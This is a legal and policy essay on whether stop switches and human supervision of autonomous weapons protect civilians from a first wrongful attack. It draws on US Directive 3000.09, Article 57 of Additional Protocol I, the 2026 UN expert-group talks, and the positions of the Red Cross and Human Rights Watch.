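The directive also requires clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A stop button that trained operators understand seems to meet this requirement, even if they can rarely press it before the first shot.

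Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but only if they attack "materiel targets", meaning equipment, not people. Patriot and Aegis would probably be exempt. The directive does not ban supervised sentries that fire at people, but their developers would need both rounds of approval.

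### Deactivation in the Pentagon's AI principles and safety precepts

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the directive applies them to weapons. The "Governable" principle requires AI systems to have "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". It also requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". A sentry that detected its mistake in time would spare the farmer. Deactivation may come too late for him, because the first unintended behaviour the sentry demonstrates may be firing at him.

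The safety precepts are more specific. As Demmick and Fornoff present them, an operator must be able to abort or end the robot's mission, and the robot should then return to a safe state. An operator who notices unsafe behaviour must take full control. Like the deactivation principle, this duty starts only when someone notices a problem.

Several other precepts apply before the first shot. One is to energise the weapon as late as possible, which would rule out leaving Foster-Miller's arming switches on all night, as in the earlier example. Another allows a weapon to fire only with the consent of a human, or of a "control entity" under criteria that the operator has set in advance. The second option suggests that a control entity need not be human, in which case software could approve the shot at the farmer. The robot is also limited to selecting targets that a human has "pre-defined". If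 the human defined them as "armed intruders", software that misread the farmer's shovel would count him as a target.

It is also unclear how binding the precepts are. Demmick and Fornoff describe them as rules that "must be followed", but also write that the design precepts should influence engineers' solutions without dictating them.

### Changes to the US rules since 2023

The 2023 directive was still the Pentagon's policy in January 2026, when Deveraux called for more guidance on how commanders should use autonomous weapons. He pointed out that the directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times, which leaves commanders to work out how much human judgement is enough. The update the White House ordered in June 2026 was due by late September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has published it.

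The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that at international talks in Geneva in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the stricter term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". This wording would not guarantee a working shutdown switch, because an operator with no means of stopping a weapon could still use it with care and in good faith.

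### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Under Article 57, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in their operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm when choosing weapons and methods. The attacking side must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

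The duty to cancel therefore depends on someone realising there is a problem. If the operator sees the shovel and has time to stop the gun, he must do so. If nobody recognises the mistake before the burst, it has not "become apparent", and the duty to cancel has probably not arisen. The earlier duties still apply, so an investigator would have to ask what the army did to verify its targets before it let the sentry fire.

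Article 57 does not expressly require every weapon to have a recall function. Armies can lawfully fire shells that nobody can call back if they take precautions beforehand. It is harder to say whether precautions before launch are enough for a weapon that searches for targets over several hours.

Governments argued about this in Geneva between 31 August and 4 September 2026. According to an unofficial machine transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway's delegate said a decision made before activation would not always be enough, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Norway backed wording, based on an Irish proposal, that would require people to keep the ability to act on their judgements while the weapon operates.

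Singapore's delegate objected that this seemed to require constant human control. He gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that people would only need to be able to apply a judgement when the law requires one.

Norway's answer works well for a drone that circles for hours, since someone may learn during that time that a school bus has entered the area. It is less useful to a crew facing a fast missile, because being able to stop the interceptor does not give them time to find out whether to stop it.

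Additional Protocol I also does not bind every state. The United States has never ratified it, and Türkiye is not a party either. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the group's wording should not extend the country's obligations or require constant direct human control.

### The UN text and the 2026 meetings

The UN negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In December 2025 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems provisionally agreed that states should ensure that an autonomous weapon can be "deactivated in a timely manner", has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both.

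The "and/or" makes this a weak requirement. A loitering munition that nobody can recall could comply by destroying itself when its fuel runs low, even if it would attack anything it mistook for a radar before then. The draft also doesn't define "timely". In the earlier timing example, a stop must take effect within 2 seconds to be timely for the first farm worker, but it can take almost 5 seconds for the second.

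UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists three more drafts from June, July and September 2026, followed by a final report. During the last round, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep a point on the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and an assurance that only a human could change its targets and mission.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what governments removed during the final session, including references to weapon design, ethics, predictability and reliability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The list does not include deactivation, which suggests the point survived in some form, but this is weak evidence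 because the list may be incomplete.

Delegates disagreed about what the proposed control measures would require of states, even if the wording were kept. In the United Nations transcript, the Red Cross delegate called the measures a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon. Israel's delegate wanted to describe them as practical tools for use "where appropriate", and Canada's did not consider them cumulative obligations. Under Israel's reading, a state could leave out the stop function and still claim to have followed the text.

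They also argued over a limit on the number of engagements. The chair had dropped it from the proposed text because a broader phrase about the scale of an operation seemed to cover it. Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross asked him to restore it. Norway's delegate said that limiting engagements, and requiring a new authorisation once the limit was reached, was a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intent. Like the attack cap in the previous section, this limit would still allow the first attack.

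By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. But the convention works by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. Its members met for a review conference in November. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that a proposal by seven countries to launch negotiations failed, and that members instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to Anews, the expert group may recommend whether the accord should be legally binding. The UN process has so far created no binding duty to fit autonomous weapons with a stop function.

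### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would make a shutdown switch less important. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, and those whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine using autonomous weapons against people in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

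It would limit the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and then lose that status when they get off. A weapon with the bus in its target library may not detect the change, whereas a tank is much less likely to become a civilian object.

These rules would forbid the sentry from firing at the farmer without a human decision, so they address the first attack directly. They would not have saved the Tornado crew, because the Patriot computer had misclassified their aircraft as a missile, which is military by nature. For such cases, the ICRC relies on other requirements, such as testing and reliable target identification.

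The ICRC's delegate told the Geneva meeting that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. The ICRC does not ask for human approval of every attack.

### Whether supervision is enough in limited settings

Relying on a supervisor with a working stop switch is easiest to justify in missile defence, where there may be no time to approve an attack and an enemy cannot jam the crew's wired controls. The targets also move in ways that few civilian objects do. If the weapon makes a mistake, the crew can keep it from making another. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 follows similar reasoning.

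Critics can reply that Patriot met most of these conditions in 2003 and still shot down two friendly aircraft. Limiting the targets to equipment did not protect the pilots inside it, and the crews did not use their controls because they believed the computer. If, as Singapore's argument suggests, a person cannot meaningfully intervene in the few seconds available in air defence, the stop button is a poor safeguard against the first wrong attack in the setting where governments most readily accept supervision.

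Supervision still makes sense where friendly or civilian objects are very unlikely to be in the weapon's path, such as around a lone warship in waters closed to other traffic. Choosing such a setting is the main safeguard against a first mistake, and the switch limits the damage if something unexpected happens. A busy air corridor in Kuwait offered much less protection against a first mistake.

### Whether the judgement before activation is enough

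Deveraux thinks that people pay too much attention to what an operator can do in the last moments of an attack. In his view, people always control an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. He compares its launch to firing other munitions, which a commander authorises after planning.

He would make that process stricter. Operators would need a special qualification, and the rank of the officer who could authorise a launch would depend on the weapon and the theatre. A checklist would cover flight paths, engagement areas, target limits and how long the weapon could operate without human contact. If a mission went wrong, the commander would have to report it, and investigators would pass on the lessons.

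One advantage of this approach is that a checklist still works when the enemy is jamming the radio. A rested staff with maps and intelligence may also make a better decision in an hour than a tired operator does in six seconds. Israel's delegate made the related argument in Geneva that people could exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its limits and the decision to activate it.

Pakistan's delegate answered that a state could satisfy such a rule by predicting in good faith that a weapon would comply with the law, regardless of whether the state could restrain the weapon afterwards. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander might plan very carefully, learn an hour later that refugees had entered the search area, and have no way to call the weapon back.

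Deveraux's limit on time without human contact partly meets this objection. If the weapon has to make contact every ten minutes, the commander can stop it at the next contact. But the comparison with other munitions gets weaker as the search gets longer, because a loitering munition may select its own target hours after launch, whereas an artillery crew chooses where a shell will hit shortly before it lands.

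Deveraux's definition of control is also too broad. He wants the Pentagon to define the human role so widely that every weapon would count as under human control, even a gun that someone switched on a month ago and then abandoned. A useful definition has to separate a well-planned mission from a reckless one. Bode (2026) suggests that the UN draft's measures seem intended to keep human control from becoming nominal.

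### Whether a person must approve each attack

On the strictest view, a person must approve each attack, and states should ban weapons that make this impossible. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack "meaningful human control". That phrase is open to some interpretation, but in its most demanding form it means that a person approves each target.

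Requiring human approval addresses the farmer's problem better than any shutdown switch does, because the gun doesn't fire unless someone approves the attack. That person can also consider facts that a target profile leaves out, such as a harvest that has brought villagers into the fields at night. Deveraux himself quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones depends on context, often political context.

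The US government replies that the law of war does not require a fixed standard of human control and that such a standard could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities. The first point is a weak objection to a new treaty, because Human Rights Watch wants to change the law. The second is stronger. Even if a treaty exempted missile defence, as Gubrud and Altmann suggest, an army that expects heavy jamming would have to give up some attacks because its operators could not approve them over a jammed link.

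Approval can also become a formality. Nigeria's delegate wanted the UN text to rule out "nominal or ineffective human involvement", and the experiments on automation bias show why. An operator who presses "approve" 200 times a night because the machine is usually right may also approve an attack on a farmer. A ban on unapproved attacks therefore also needs rules on operators' workload and displays. Even so, requiring approval gives the operator a chance to prevent the first wrong attack, which supervision often does not.

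### Whether to compare machines with soldiers

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well and controls his emotions. Real soldiers are frightened, tired and prone to bias, and they kill the wrong people too. On this view, the question is whether an autonomous weapon makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it would replace.

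The same reasoning applies to the first wrongful attack. Nobody can stop a human guard's bullet after he mistakes a shovel for a rifle, and armies do not send guards home for that reason. If guards shot the wrong person in 3 of every 1,000 encounters and a robot did so in 1, replacing the guards would save two people per 1,000 encounters, even if the robot had no switch at all. (These rates are invented.)

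Nobody has reliable rates for such a comparison, partly because accident reports leave out mistakes that people caught in time. A robot that does well in tests may do worse against an enemy who has learned to deceive it. Deveraux cites another philosopher, Leonard Kahn, who says that "there is no algorithm for determining whether someone is a combatant". Deveraux answers that machines could learn the typical signs of one, such as a weapon, an enemy uniform and presence in enemy-held territory. That may work better against a uniformed army than against fighters who dress like farmers.

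Average error rates can also hide the risk that robots running the same software all make the same mistake at once. The ability to switch off the whole fleet then matters a great deal, but comparing one robot with one guard leaves it out.

Even if robots did better than soldiers, a robot with human approval might do better still. If operators refused half of the robot's wrong targets, for example, the error rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Heller's argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who assumes that humans rarely make mistakes, but it does not show that an army should remove human approval when there is time for it.

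### Responsibility when the switch worked

Suppose the gun hits the farmer, the operator then presses the button, and the gun shuts down as its designers intended. The GGE on LAWS draft says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and that states must ensure individual accountability, but it does not specify who among the people involved is accountable.

If the gun fired before the operator could have stopped it, as in the earlier timing example, he had no real chance to save the farmer. He would bear more responsibility if he had left his post or ignored a warning. But he is easy to blame because he had the switch. The reprimand recommended after the second Patriot shootdown suggests that the person holding a stop switch can be blamed even when it gave him little power to prevent the attack.

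The commander chose where to put the sentry gun, which targets it could attack and whether it needed approval. Deveraux would hold commanders accountable for the missions they authorise. That is reasonable if the commanders received honest information about the gun. If the developers knew that it confused shovels with rifles and did not tell the army, they bear much of the responsibility. Officials who approved the gun despite poor test results would share it.

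An honest mistake would be unlikely to lead to criminal punishment. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if someone intentionally directed the attack at them. The operator, the commander and the engineers may all have wanted the gun to fire only at armed intruders. The state is easier to hold responsible, since Additional Protocol I makes each party responsible for the acts of its armed forces. But the protocol requires compensation only for violations, and a state could argue that its forces committed none because they took every feasible precaution.

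*Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. The argument is persuasive for the operator, who cannot fairly be held responsible for a shot he could not prevent, but less so for the commander, who could have chosen another weapon or required approval.

### Knowing that the stop will come too late

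If a commander knows that the gun usually fires before anyone can stop it, he cannot treat the switch as a precaution against the first wrong attack. Article 57 requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods, so he has to look for other precautions, such as a smaller area, a human approval step or a different weapon. The UN draft would also prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

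How much this knowledge matters depends on where the weapon will operate. Suppose the sentry's software mistakes 1 percent of civilians for intruders, and its supervisor always reacts too late to prevent the first burst. At a fence where 20 villagers walk past every night, the army should expect a wrongful attack about once every five nights. At a desert outpost where one civilian passes each month, it should expect one about every eight years, even though the switch works equally well at both places. A commander who left the gun active at the village fence would be accepting a level of harm he could easily predict.

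Deploying an autonomous weapon can be lawful even when operators cannot stop its first attack. As Singapore's delegate noted in Geneva, the legal standard concerns the effects people can anticipate and does not require perfect prediction. An anti-missile gun in an empty stretch of sea may meet that standard even if nobody can intervene in time.

An army will also find it much harder to excuse a wrongful attack as unforeseeable once an accident or failed test has revealed the fault behind it, as when Patriot misclassified objects in pre-war tests. Its commanders may still decide to use the weapon, but they have to justify that decision by showing what protects the first person in front of it, and a switch that works a few seconds later does not protect that person.
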